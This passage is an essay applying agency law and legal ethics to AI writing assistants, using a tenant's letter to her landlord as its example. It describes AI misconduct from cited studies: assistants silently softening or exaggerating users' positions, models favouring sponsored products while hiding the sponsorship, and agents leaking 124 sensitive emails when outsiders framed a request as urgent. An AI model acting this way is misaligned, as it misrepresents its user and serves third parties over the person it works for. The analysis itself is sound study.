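Together, these sections let an agent who disagrees with an instruction raise the problem with the principal instead of quietly changing the message. If the neighbour knows that the landlord has another tenant lined up for the flat, he should tell the current tenant before he writes that she will probably leave. If she still wants to include that line, he should write it.

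### A test for changes of stance

These rules suggest that an AI assistant may change the user's stance only if it reasonably believes that this user wants the change, judging by her instruction, its purpose and the custom for that kind of message. A person checking the assistant's work can ask what a reasonable reader of the same conversation would have concluded, so no one has to decide whether software has beliefs.

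Good intentions therefore don't matter. If an assistant misread the tenant's moderate complaint as a strong one, as GPT-5.4 did with some of its own arguments, it would write her a furious letter. That letter would fail the test even though the assistant appeared to do what she asked.

Other people's preferences are also weak evidence of what the tenant wants. Writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment usually preferred the AI's paragraph to their own, but even if this suggests that people want to sound surer of themselves, a developer should not assume that the tenant does. A developer also cannot defend softening on the grounds that AI tools customarily do it. DeMott notes that when agents in an industry customarily deal with their principals on their own account, a principal who is unaware of the custom has not consented to it. Likewise, a user who does not know that models tend to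 add caveats has not asked for them.

The test stretches Section 2.01, which covers action with legal consequences for the principal. Many of the changes that models make, such as a warmer greeting, have no such consequences, though some parts of the tenant's letter might. Telling the landlord about a fault can matter in a later dispute over repairs, and a firm statement that she is leaving could matter under her lease. For everything else, the test borrows the law's method of reading instructions, and a court might never enforce the result.

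### What "make it more professional" permits

Suppose the tenant has written her own draft:

> Nine days with no heating is a joke. Get someone out here this week. If you don't, I'll probably leave when the lease ends.

She asks the assistant to make it more professional. It could return this:

> The heating has been off for nine days, and I am very frustrated. Please send someone to repair it this week. If you do not, I will probably leave when my lease ends.

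She is asking for a change of manner, presumably so that the landlord will take her seriously. Professional letters often contain demands and warnings, so the assistant can remove the slang but must keep "this week". Replacing it with "at your earliest convenience" would make the sentence sound more professional, but the sentence would also ask for less, and nothing in her request suggests she wants that.

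Some people use "professional" to mean "less confrontational". If the tenant had explained, while working on an earlier letter, that by "professional" she means "without threats", and the assistant had that explanation available, her meaning would govern under section 2.02 and the assistant could take the threat out. Without some sign like this, the assistant would be guessing that she wanted the threat removed.

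Insults are harder to classify. If a user calls her landlord a crook, she might be venting or accusing the landlord of dishonesty. She probably wants the word removed, but removing it could also remove an allegation, so the assistant should tell her that it has taken the word out.

The assistant needs to ask the user what she means when her request has two plausible readings that would give the landlord different beliefs about what she wants or will do. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, an agent who acts reasonably on an ambiguous instruction is not liable for damages if the principal later repudiates the act. This leniency makes most sense when the agent cannot reach the principal. An assistant can usually ask the user during the conversation, so it is harder to call an unnecessary guess reasonable.

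A user who wants a three-line letter will not answer ten questions about it. If she will read the draft, the assistant can usually take the likelier reading and note it above the text, for example that it has kept "this week" as the deadline. A draft commits her to nothing until someone sends it. If the assistant will send the message itself, it should ask first. She could approve the letter afterwards, which lawyers call ratification, but the landlord would already have read it.

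### Three additions to the tenant's letter

The tenant set no deadline in the original request and did not mention the rent. An assistant might think of several ways to make the letter more effective.

| Possible addition | If she will read the draft | If the assistant will send it |
|---|---|---|
| "Please let me know when someone can come" | Include | Include |
| "Please reply by Friday" | Include and point out | Ask first |
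| "I will leave unless you fix it by Friday" | Leave out | Leave out |
| A request for lower rent | Suggest separately | Leave out unless she agrees |
| A threat to withhold rent | Leave out | Leave out |

What the assistant adds about timing can change her message a little or a lot. Asking when someone can come is incidental to getting a repair. Asking for a reply by Friday is common in letters of complaint and serves the same purpose, but it sets a date that she may have to follow up on, and she might have picked another. Tying her departure to Friday changes her threat, as it did in the strengthened letter.

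A request for lower rent is a new demand. It might be sensible, since she has paid for nine days in a flat without heating, and in some places the law would entitle her to a reduction. But the landlord can fix the heating without changing the rent, so her request for a repair doesn't include a request for lower rent. Adding one could also turn a simple repair into an argument about money. She would probably want to know that a reduction may be available, so the assistant should tell her and let her decide, as Section 8.11 suggests.

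The threat to withhold rent fails most clearly. Nothing she said implies it, and it could do her serious harm. In many places a tenant who stops paying risks eviction even if the landlord has neglected repairs. Where the law allows withholding, it often requires formal notice or payment into a separate account. If she asks for the threat herself, the assistant should warn her about the risk. If she still wants it and it is lawful where she lives, section 8.09 would require a human agent in the assistant's place to write it.

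### Agents and tools

An obvious objection is that the assistant, unlike a neighbour, is not a legal person. Under a comment on section 1.04 of the Restatement, computer programs can be neither principals nor agents, because both must be able to hold rights and owe duties. As Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, the Restatement classes programs with animals and inanimate objects, as instrumentalities of the people who use them.

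The comment says that this is so "at present", and Powell argues that it should now change. In his view, the drafters had in mind automated programs that follow preset instructions, whereas autonomous systems can plan and cope with events that nobody anticipated. Current assistants can do this, but the Restatement's rule does not depend on ability. A program that negotiates well still has no money to pay damages. Powell also describes an indirect route, proposed by the law professor Shawn Bayern, in which a program controls a limited liability company with no human members. The company would be the legal person, but most tenants who use an assistant to write to their landlords will not do so through such a company.

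Two American commercial laws use the term "electronic agent", but neither makes a program an agent in the Restatement's sense. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that can start or respond to a transaction "without review or action by an individual". Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts made through electronic agents, if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The official comments to the uniform act describe the program as a tool of the person using it, though they also allow for the possibility that programs may one day act autonomously and leave courts room to respond.

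Treating an assistant as a tool could leave the tenant worse off than if she had used a person. If a neighbour acting for her exceeds his authority, and she has done nothing to make the landlord think he had it, his promise does not bind her. A tool has no authority to exceed, so if her assistant accepts a rent increase in an exchange with the landlord's software, she may have to argue about mistake or attribution instead. A rule in the uniform act lets individuals escape some errors they make when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, but it does not cover errors made by their own.

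The best-known case about a chatbot's words is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that customers could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and it refused to pay. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the website. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

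In *Moffatt*, the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had carelessly given a customer false information that the customer relied on. Riedl and Desai describe the chatbot as having authorised a lower fare than the policy allowed, but the tribunal did not need to decide what the chatbot had authority to offer. The case also concerned a company's own chatbot speaking to a customer, whereas the tenant is using another company's software to speak to her landlord. *Moffatt* does not establish whether she or the developer should bear the loss if the software misstates her position. Although it is a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts, it does show that a business has little hope of avoiding responsibility for its chatbot by treating it as a separate party.

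### Liability and conduct

If an assistant drops "probably" from the tenant's letter and the landlord promises the flat to someone new, a court might have to decide whether the letter binds her and whether the developer owes her anything. The court cannot settle these questions under agency law by treating the software as her agent. But the assistant should have kept the word whatever the court decides, even if nobody had lost anything. Most of the objections in recent legal writing on AI agents are about liability, so that writing is easier to assess if liability is kept separate from what the assistant should write.

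Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds the common law useful as a source of principles. He takes the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform, and asks which platforms it may use, when it must report back or seek consent, and whether it may hand work to other agents. Sections 2.02 and 8.11 address the same questions for people. But Kolt doubts that the usual methods of paying, monitoring and punishing agents will do much to govern systems whose decisions people cannot interpret and which act at great speed and scale. Software does not risk a lawsuit or embarrassment, as a neighbour who ignores the tenant's instructions does. Kolt's doubts are about how to secure good conduct, not about what it consists of, so someone still has to build that conduct into the system and check for it.

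Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, propose much the same division of labour. They treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, which engineers can pursue by their own methods, and they oppose applying it directly to software. One method is to limit what an AI agent can do through APIs, the interfaces by which programs make requests of each other. An email service might, for instance, let an assistant save drafts but not send them. This would limit sending more reliably than any threat of a lawsuit, but it would not control wording, since the service would accept a draft with or without "probably" in it. Two of their other proposals are more relevant to wording: training models towards the duties that agency law imposes, and having AI agents explain themselves in ways that let users step in before a mistake takes effect.

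*Agents Aren't Agents*, a more sceptical position paper by Cheong and colleagues, argues that the comparison misleads users into thinking an AI agent owes them a human agent's loyalty. A human agent usually answers to one principal, whereas the model's trainer, its host, the app's developer and the user all steer what an AI agent does. The paper also rejects treating the software as a subagent, someone an agent appoints to do part of the work, because a subagent must be personally liable and put the principal's interests ahead of the appointing agent's. It concludes that the only plausible legal agent is the company providing the service, which would have to take full responsibility for what its software does.

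Providers can use their terms of service to limit what users can claim, as Cheong and colleagues acknowledge, and a court may find that a company acting at a customer's request is not the customer's agent. DeMott discusses a case in which people who had bid for hotel rooms through Priceline argued that it was their agent and should have told them that it kept the difference between their bid and the hotel's rate. They lost because they had no control over how Priceline got the rooms. Someone who instructs an assistant line by line has more control than those bidders did, but the company still decides how the model behaves.

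The paper's point that developers' instructions override users', for reasons of safety and security, does affect the standard of conduct. Section 8.09 requires a human agent to follow every lawful instruction, but an assistant cannot promise to do so. If a developer's rule keeps the assistant from writing the tenant's threat, she has not authorised a weaker one, and the assistant has to tell her that it has left the threat out.

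## Whose interests and opinions may shape the wording

The tenant's instructions leave her neighbour plenty of choice over wording, which he could use for his own ends. Suppose the landlord has offered him a cheap parking space, and he tones down her letter to stay on good terms. He may not have disobeyed any instruction, but he has breached the duty of loyalty in section 8.01 of the Restatement, which requires an agent to "act loyally for the principal's benefit" in everything connected with the agency.

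The next sections of the American Law Institute's text list particular kinds of disloyalty. The neighbour may not take a material benefit from the landlord in connection with the letter (8.02) or act for the landlord in the same dealings (8.03). He may not compete with the tenant or help someone who does (8.04). If his sister wants the flat, he has a reason to make the threat to leave firmer than the tenant made it, so disloyalty can strengthen a message as well as soften it. He also may not use the tenant's confidential information for his own purposes or anyone else's (8.05), for instance by telling the landlord that she has nowhere else to go.

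The tenant can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, but section 8.06 makes this fairly hard. The neighbour must act in good faith, deal fairly with her and tell her any facts that he knows, or should know, would affect her decision. Her consent must also cover a specific act, or a type of act that she could expect in the ordinary course of the arrangement. General permission to act in his own interest sometimes would not be enough.

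A neighbour with nothing to gain might still tone the letter down because he thinks a milder one would serve her better, and he could justify this by citing the words "for the principal's benefit". But his duty to follow her lawful instructions counts against softening it. Lawyers often face this conflict, and their professional rules cover it in more detail.

### Frank advice before full advocacy

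American states write their own rules for lawyers, usually based on the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Minnesota's Rule 1.2(a) (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Rule 1.2 Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority*) requires a lawyer to abide by the client's decisions about the objectives of the representation and to consult the client about the means. The client decides whether to settle and, in a criminal case, how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify.

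According to the official comments, clients normally defer to their lawyers on technical, legal and tactical matters, while lawyers usually defer to clients on expense and on "concern for third persons who might be adversely affected". How hard to be on a landlord is partly the kind of question lawyers usually leave to clients, so a lawyer would have less reason to overrule the tenant on it than on a point of housing law.

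When the rule does not settle a disagreement about means, the lawyer and client should talk and look for a solution both can accept. If they fail, the lawyer may withdraw over a fundamental disagreement, and the client may dismiss the lawyer. A lawyer who intends to go against the client's instructions must first consult the client. None of these options involves appearing to go along with the client while presenting a weaker version of the client's position.

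Under Rule 1.2(b), representing a client does not amount to endorsing the client's political, economic, social or moral views. A lawyer who finds a client's position distasteful therefore has no need to show distance from it by adding a doubt. An assistant has even less need to, since the tenant's letter goes out under her name and the landlord will read any doubt in it as hers.

A lawyer's advice should include the lawyer's own opinion. Rule 2.1 requires independent judgment and candid advice, which may cover moral, economic, social and political considerations as well as law. Washington State Bar News' *RPC 2.1* (2025) notes that the rule has stayed essentially the same since the ABA adopted its version in 1983. The comments in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 2.1 Advisor* allow a lawyer to put bad news "in as acceptable a form as honesty permits", but not to withhold it because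 it might upset the client. Lawyers generally wait for clients to ask for advice, but they may offer it unasked whenever that seems to be in the client's interest, and may be required to when the client is heading for substantial legal trouble.

Together, the rules imply a sequence in which the lawyer tells the client frankly and in private what is wrong with the plan, the client decides, and the lawyer then presents the client's position in full. Under the ABA's preamble, the same lawyer is both an advisor, who explains the client's rights and obligations and what they mean in practice, and an advocate, who "zealously asserts the client's position". Problems arise when a lawyer gives advice in front of the audience, because doubts meant for the client then become part of the client's own case.

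### Three cases about overruling a client

In three cases, the US Supreme Court considered how far a lawyer may depart from a client's position for the client's own good. All three involved people convicted of serious crimes, and in two the lawyer was trying to save the client's life.

In the case that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), prosecutors charged Robert McCoy with murdering his estranged wife's mother, stepfather and son. McCoy said that he had been out of the state and that corrupt police had killed them. His lawyer, Larry English, did not believe him and thought that admitting the killings offered the best chance of avoiding a death sentence. McCoy objected at every opportunity. English still told the jury that McCoy had committed the murders, and argued that his mental state had kept him from forming the intent that first-degree murder requires. McCoy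 testified and contradicted his lawyer. The jury convicted him on all three counts and returned three death verdicts.

The court ordered a new trial by six votes to three. It held that the Sixth Amendment, which guarantees criminal defendants the assistance of counsel, lets the defendant choose the objective of the defence. Quoting an earlier case, it said that "an assistant, however expert, is still an assistant". The court accepted that a lawyer could reasonably think a confession gave the best chance of avoiding execution. But McCoy may have cared more about not admitting that he had killed members of his family, or preferred a slim hope of acquittal to life in prison. He did not have to show that English's strategy had made the result worse, because the trial court violated his rights as soon as it let English take over a decision that belonged to McCoy.

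English's disbelief did not excuse him either. The court said that Louisiana's ethics rules might have stopped him from presenting McCoy's alibi if he had known it was perjury, but that no rule required him to tell the jury the opposite. Likewise, an assistant that doubts whether the heating has been off for nine days can ask the tenant about it, but its doubt does not entitle it to write "a little while" in her name.

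*McCoy* plainly covers a client who has stated an objective and objects when the lawyer abandons it, but how far it reaches beyond that is less clear. Smith (2018) reports in *Criminal Defendant's Sixth Amendment Right to Autonomy in Maintaining Innocence*, a note for the US Congress, that some observers called the decision groundbreaking, while others, including the three dissenting justices, suggested that it may have limited application.

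In *Florida v. Nixon*, which the same court had decided in 2004, the client said almost nothing about his lawyer's trial strategy. Joe Elton Nixon had described to police in detail how he kidnapped and killed a woman, and the other evidence against him was overwhelming. His lawyer, Michael Corin, offered guilty pleas in exchange for a life sentence. When the prosecutors refused, Corin decided to concede the killing at trial so that the jury would trust him when he asked for mercy. He explained this plan to Nixon at least three times, and Nixon neither approved nor protested. The jury recommended death, and Florida's highest court eventually ordered a new trial because Nixon had never expressly agreed to the concession.

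The US Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. It held that Corin had a duty to explain his strategy and had done so, so a court should ask only whether the strategy was reasonable. The justices distinguished his concession from a guilty plea, which needs the defendant's own consent because it gives up the trial. After Corin's concession, the state still had to prove its case, and he could still challenge evidence and preserve Nixon's right to appeal. The court added that a similar concession in a trial without a possible death sentence might be a closer question.

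Users often accept an AI assistant's draft without comment, but *Nixon* does not justify treating their silence as approval of changes they don't know about. Nixon's silence counted because Corin had told him what he planned to do. A user who accepts a letter without knowing that the assistant softened it has had no such explanation. Corin also had to conduct a trial for a client who would not direct him, whereas an assistant can usually fall back on what the user wrote.

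In the third case, the lawyer did leave out arguments the client wanted to make. A New York jury had convicted David Barnes of robbery and assault, and the state appointed Michael Melinger to handle his appeal. Barnes sent Melinger a list of arguments. Melinger rejected most of them, sent back a list of seven he was considering, and asked for Barnes's thoughts. In his brief he argued three, two of which Barnes had suggested. He also submitted a brief that Barnes had written. A federal appeals court later held that Melinger should have argued every nonfrivolous point Barnes asked for.

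In *Jones v. Barnes* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a defendant has no constitutional right to make an appointed lawyer press particular arguments against the lawyer's professional judgment. The majority relied on advocates' view that weak arguments dilute strong ones, and on the limited time available in an appeal, where judges may allow only 15 minutes of oral argument.

Two justices dissented. Justice Brennan accepted the advice about weak arguments but thought the client should be free to ignore it. A defendant might want to insist on an argument for political reasons, or to protect someone else. Brennan also warned that poor defendants already mistrust the lawyers the state gives them, and that letting those lawyers disregard their wishes would make this worse. A trial calls for hundreds of quick decisions, he wrote, but a lawyer and client have time to discuss which points to appeal.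 Justice Blackmun agreed with the majority's result and much of the dissent. He thought the Constitution did not require Melinger to argue every point, but professional ethics required a lawyer to give his best advice and then accept the client's choice.

| Decision in a legal case | Who makes it | Nearest equivalent in the tenant's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to plead guilty, testify, appeal or maintain innocence; in a civil case, whether to settle | The client | What she objects to, what she demands, whether she threatens to leave |
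| Whether to adopt a strategy that the lawyer has explained and the client has not answered | The lawyer, within reason | Whether to keep a change that the assistant has pointed out in a draft |
| Which arguments to make and how to order them | The lawyer, after consulting the client | Which facts and reasons to put first |

The last row gives an assistant less freedom than it gave Melinger. In *Barnes*, the Court decided only the minimum that the Constitution requires of appointed lawyers, and the majority said the profession could consider a practice desirable even if the Constitution didn't require it. The Court's reasoning also depended on lawyers knowing better than their clients what persuades judges. But the tenant, unlike the assistant, has met the landlord, and she may know that he ignored three polite messages last winter. Blackmun's version, in which the representative advises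 and the client chooses, suits her case better.

### A tenant who seems too blunt

Suppose the tenant asks the assistant only to check the spelling in her draft, which calls nine days without heating "a joke" and tells the landlord to "get someone out here this week". The assistant predicts that this wording will annoy the landlord and delay the repair. It should tell her so, explain why, and perhaps offer a calmer opening alongside hers. The corrected draft should still contain both phrases. She can then use the calmer opening if the advice convinces her.

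If she had asked the assistant to persuade the landlord to send someone this week, it would have more freedom over the wording. She would have set a goal without saying how to reach it, so the assistant could write a calm first draft and mention that it had chosen that tone. But tone can also be part of the message. She might reply that she wants him to know how angry she is, even if he takes longer to come. Her anger is then part of what she wants to communicate, much as McCoy wanted to maintain his innocence whatever it did to his sentence. The assistant should express that anger at full strength, not keep the word "joke" and surround it with apologies.

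Advice can also become pressure. If the assistant repeats its warning under every draft, she may give in just to finish the letter. One clear warning about tone is enough unless something changes. If she adds a sentence that could make her lose the flat, that new risk calls for new advice under Rule 2.1.

All of this assumes the tenant can make the decision. For clients who appear to have diminished capacity, the comments to Rule 1.2 refer lawyers to a separate rule. An assistant will sometimes have reason to doubt a user's capacity too, but a rude letter about a cold flat is poor evidence that it is diminished.

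### The company behind the assistant

The neighbour works only for the tenant, but a company trained the model behind the tenant's assistant, and another company may have built it into an app with its own instructions. Suppose landlords pay a letting platform to advertise their flats, and the platform gives tenants a free writing assistant that it has instructed to keep messages to landlords positive. When the tenant types in her complaint, she gets back something like the softened letter, and she would probably take its mildness for good style.

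Concern about such conflicts predates ChatGPT. In *AI loyalty*, which discussed assistants such as Alexa and Siri, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) called a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes them transparent and puts the user's interests first. They wanted designers to remove clear conflicts, tell users prominently about any that remained, and disclose the system's goals so that users or auditors could compare them with the user's own.

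Aguirre and colleagues, who were thinking more about purchases and personal data than wording, suggested that a loyal assistant should ideally learn a user's values from the user's choices. This could backfire when the assistant writes letters. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment usually preferred the AI's paragraphs, even though most of them disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, so an assistant that learned only from such choices would learn to exaggerate.

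Aguirre and colleagues also considered an objection from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user has accidentally booked his twentieth-anniversary dinner for the same evening as dinner with a visiting secretary-general, so a perfectly loyal assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues replied that a truly loyal assistant also reflects the user's own manners and regard for other people. The tenant wants her heating back, but she may not want the assistant to invent a sick child to hurry the landlord.

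Six years later, companies sell agents that can spend their users' money, and the proposals have become more specific. In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue that developers and deployers should owe users a duty of loyalty when their agents act with delegated authority, especially in fields such as health and finance. The companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent's decisions. They could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm users' interests, or use data from the agent's work for other purposes without informed consent. They would also need the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

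Genasci Smith and colleagues do not think disclosure is enough, because a user seldom sees the options an agent passed over. A traveller whose agent books an affiliated hotel may never learn that a cheaper one had better reviews. A letter is somewhat easier to check, since the tenant can read all of it before it goes out. But she cannot see the letter an assistant without the platform's instructions would have written, and a notice that the platform "works with landlords" would not show her which sentences to look at.

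It is unclear whether the platform already owes the tenant a duty. Genasci Smith and colleagues regard agency law as a template for the duty but think imposing it will take a statute or regulation, partly because users lack the direct control over these companies that an agency relationship requires. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026) that courts can begin imposing it now. They would look at how a company markets and designs its system, how the system presents itself, and how users rely on it. A platform that advertised "an advocate for tenants" would then be more likely to be held to the duty than one that advertised a grammar checker. Marks would also stop companies from disclaiming these duties in boilerplate terms of service. Section 8.06 supports him by analogy, since a clause that nobody reads does not give the tenant the facts she would need to consent.

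Companies have a reason to resist a duty of loyalty to users. Consumer Reports' *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents*, an account of a 2025 workshop at Stanford, contrasts a provider that accepts this duty with one that says it only supplies a tool and leaves the user to bear the risk. The second position looks safer for the provider, although the first might attract customers. Because a provider could promise loyalty and fail to deliver it, participants proposed independent audits and simulated tasks to check what agents actually do.

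A deeper objection is that an assistant cannot be loyal to one person. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, develops the point about multiple controllers from *Agents Aren't Agents*, by Cheong and colleagues. Outsiders may bribe a human agent, but they cannot rewrite how the agent thinks. The company that trains a model shapes its reasoning directly, and strangers can influence it through the text it reads. The paper cites tests by Wu and others in which most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. They did this through omission and slanted framing rather than outright lies, as in the softened letter.

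The paper also describes outsiders getting AI agents to do what they wanted. In one case, agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than their owner presented the request as urgent. A landlord could try something similar by replying that another tenant's repair is an emergency and asking the assistant to confirm that the user's repair will wait.

Cheong and colleagues are probably right that no developer can promise undivided loyalty, but lawyers sometimes work under divided control too. When an insurer hires a lawyer to defend a policyholder, the comments to Rule 1.2 allow the representation to be limited to matters related to the insurance. Brennan noted in *Barnes* that the people who drafted the rule's commentary were mainly concerned with this relationship. The limit must be reasonable, and the client must give informed consent. Within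 that limit, the lawyer must still work competently and follow the client's objectives.

A similar line would work for assistants. A letting platform may offer one that handles only repair requests if it tells the tenant, who can then write her other messages herself or go elsewhere. Even if landlords pay for the platform, it must not have the assistant write a milder repair request than she asked for, because that changes what she appears to have said.

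### The model's own leanings

An AI assistant can favour some positions over others without having anything to gain, because its training may have led it to produce arguments for one side more readily. Aguirre and colleagues suggested that an assistant could be more loyal than a doctor or lawyer because it presumably has no salary or pride to protect, but lacking those interests would not prevent this bias.

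The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 1.2 Scope of Representation* advises lawyers to consider whether they have a conflict of interest if their political views might materially limit their willingness or ability to pursue a client's objectives. A lawyer who recognises the problem can refer the client to another lawyer. This protection is weaker with AI, because a model may lean one way without showing it in any single letter, and the user's alternatives may lean the same way.

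Röttger, Hackenburg and others used IssueBench, a 2025 test, to look for such leanings. They combined about 3,900 templates for writing requests, such as for a blog post, with neutral, favourable and unfavourable versions of 212 political issues from real conversations with chatbots, which gave 2.49 million prompts. They found that models commonly and persistently favoured one side of an issue, and that different models had remarkably similar biases. On a subset of issues where they could compare the models with American voters, all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

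The neutral prompts show that when a user names a topic but no position, the model may fall back on its default, as in Fulay and colleagues' trustee votes. A tenant who asks for "a letter about rent control to my councillor" runs this risk, but if she says that she opposes rent control and why, the assistant has a position to follow.

She also needs the assistant to argue that position as well as it would argue the opposite one. *Measuring political bias in Claude*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, reports a test of this using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair asked for help from opposing political perspectives. A Claude model then judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, checking, for instance, whether one was a full essay and the other a few grudging paragraphs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%,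 Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Developers have since replaced these models, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it tested its own product with its own grader, although two competitors scored slightly higher.

High scores on such a test are good news for users with unpopular opinions, but they do not show that a model represents anyone faithfully. The test compares the two answers with each other, not with what a particular user believes. A model that turned every moderate opinion into a strong one, as GPT-5.4 tended to do in Liu and colleagues' study, could still get a perfect score if it did so equally on both sides.

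Anthropic also measured how often the answers acknowledged opposing views, and treated this as desirable. That is often right when someone asks a chatbot to explain a political question, but in a letter that a user will sign, an unrequested counterargument softens the user's position. The tenant who opposes rent control may want to hear the best case for it before she writes, and a lawyer following Rule 2.1 would tell her. But that case should appear in her letter to the councillor only if she decides to include it.

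The same method would work for private disputes, where a model might favour one side for reasons other than party politics. A tester could give an assistant the tenant's complaint about nine days without heating, and then a landlord's complaint that the rent is nine days late. Both messages would demand action this week and use "probably" in the warning. If the assistant keeps the tenant's deadline but changes the landlord's to "when you are able to", it has favoured the tenant. If it removes both deadlines, it has treated the two equally but misrepresented them both.

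## What the assistant owes the people it addresses

An assistant loyal to the tenant will argue her side and leave the landlord to argue his own, but it still owes him some honesty. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules, reprinted in ACC's *Ethical Quandaries in Legal Practice* (2024), a lawyer who negotiates should seek an advantage for the client "consistent with requirements of honest dealings with others". A comment to Rule 4.4 adds that a lawyer must put the client's interests first but may not disregard the rights of others.

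Representing the tenant faithfully and being honest with the landlord are separate obligations. The softened letter, which turned nine days into "a little while", let the tenant down without telling the landlord anything false. If she asks the assistant to write that the heating has been off for three weeks, the letter will say exactly what she wants, but it will deceive him. The assistant should therefore strengthen a letter only if the tenant wants it to and the stronger wording doesn't mislead the reader.

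### False statements to an opponent

Model Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer acting for a client from knowingly making "a false statement of material fact or law to a third ...". Washington Courts' *RPC 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* (1985) reproduces the rule with comments. Every American state has some version of it. California was the last to adopt one, in 2018, according to Hendlin's *The New Rule 4.1 "Truthfulness in Statements to Others"*.

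The words "material" and "knowingly" both narrow the rule. A fact is material if a reasonable person would consider it important in deciding what to do. How long the heating has been off is plainly material, but the exact hour the tenant noticed probably isn't. Minnesota's version, *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes), omits "material", so it covers any false statement of fact or law that a lawyer knowingly makes.

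"Knowingly" means with actual knowledge, which the State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* describes as a higher standard than negligence. A lawyer doesn't have to investigate everything a client says before repeating it, and an assistant can likewise write "nine days" because the tenant said so. But a lawyer who repeats someone else's statement knowing it is false has made a misrepresentation. If the tenant says nine days and then asks the assistant to write "three weeks", the assistant has the true figure from the same conversation, so it can't treat the false one as her claim alone.

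Rule 8.4(c) is broader than Rule 4.1. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 8.4 Misconduct* prohibits "conduct involving dishonesty, fraud, deceit, or misrepresentation", and doesn't mention material facts or what the lawyer knew. It can cover dishonest conduct that involves no false statement. Read literally, it would also forbid a lawyer to tell an opponent that the traffic was bad when it wasn't. The ABA's ethics committee rejected that reading. Thomas Spahn, a lawyer who summarised the committee's opinion, explains that a ban on every misrepresentation, however trivial and whatever the lawyer's state of mind, would make Rule 4.1 redundant.

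### Silence and half-truths

Lawyers generally have no duty to volunteer facts to an opponent, and Rule 1.6 usually forbids them to reveal what they learn while representing a client. According to the Jacksonville Daily Record's *Professional Column*, a lawyer in a negotiation may, for example, not mention that the client is desperate to settle, will soon run out of money for the case, or would make a terrible witness.

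If the tenant has told the assistant that she hasn't started looking for another flat, it should leave that out of the letter, since the information would weaken her position and she never asked to share it. But the assistant may not write that she has signed a lease elsewhere. Similarly, when a judge asks how much a client has authorised a lawyer to pay, the lawyer may decline to answer but may not answer falsely, according to the law firm Campolo, Middleton & McCormick. The assistant rarely has to lie to keep a secret, because the person asking has no right to the answer.

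Confidentiality also has limits. Rule 4.1(b) requires a lawyer to disclose a material fact if that is necessary to avoid assisting a client's crime or fraud, unless Rule 1.6 prohibits the disclosure. Usually the lawyer can withdraw instead, though the lawyer may also have to disown a document already sent. An Illinois ethics opinion summarised in the Illinois State Bar Association's *Read Illinois Rule of Professional Conduct 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* allows a lawyer who knows of a client's fraud to reveal confidential information to third parties to prevent, lessen or rectify it. A lawyer who does not reveal the fraud will probably still have to stop acting for the client.

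Half-truths are harder to spot than lies. The comments to Rule 4.1 treat "partially true but misleading statements" as misrepresentations, along with omissions that amount to false statements. If the tenant went with a friend to see a flat the friend might rent, she could truthfully write, "I viewed a flat on Saturday." But in a letter that also mentions leaving, the landlord would conclude that she was looking for a new home. An assistant that knew why she went should leave the sentence out.

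Whether an omission misleads can depend on what the reader already knows. Suppose the landlord sent an engineer on the fourth day, when the tenant was out. A letter to the landlord that says only that the heating has been off for nine days doesn't deceive him, because he knows about the visit. The same statement in a complaint to the council could suggest that he had done nothing. An assistant that reuses the letter for a new audience has to check it again, even if the wording stays the same.

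A statement can also become misleading later. Slides from ACC describe *In re Williams*, a 1992 Oregon case in which a lawyer returned some money without telling a landlord. The court held that the lawyer should have expected an earlier statement to persuade the landlord to hold off, and that failing to report the return broke the ethics rules. An assistant that corresponds with a landlord for several weeks could make a similar mistake. If it writes that the tenant has set this month's rent aside, and she then spends the money, it can't keep relying on the first message to delay the landlord.

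### Courts are owed more

A lawyer who addresses a court is partly responsible for whether the court gets the facts right. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-503.3. Candor toward the tribunal*, the state's version of Model Rule 3.3, forbids lawyers from knowingly making false statements of fact or law to a tribunal, even immaterial ones. They must also disclose binding legal authority that goes against their client if the other side has missed it.

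| | Opponent | Court |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly false statement of fact | Forbidden if material | Forbidden |
| Binding law that hurts the client | The lawyer may stay silent | The lawyer must disclose it if the other side has not |
| Client's lowest acceptable offer | The lawyer may usually misstate it | The lawyer may withhold it but not misstate it |
| Confidentiality | Can prevent disclosure | Gives way when the lawyer must correct falsehoods |

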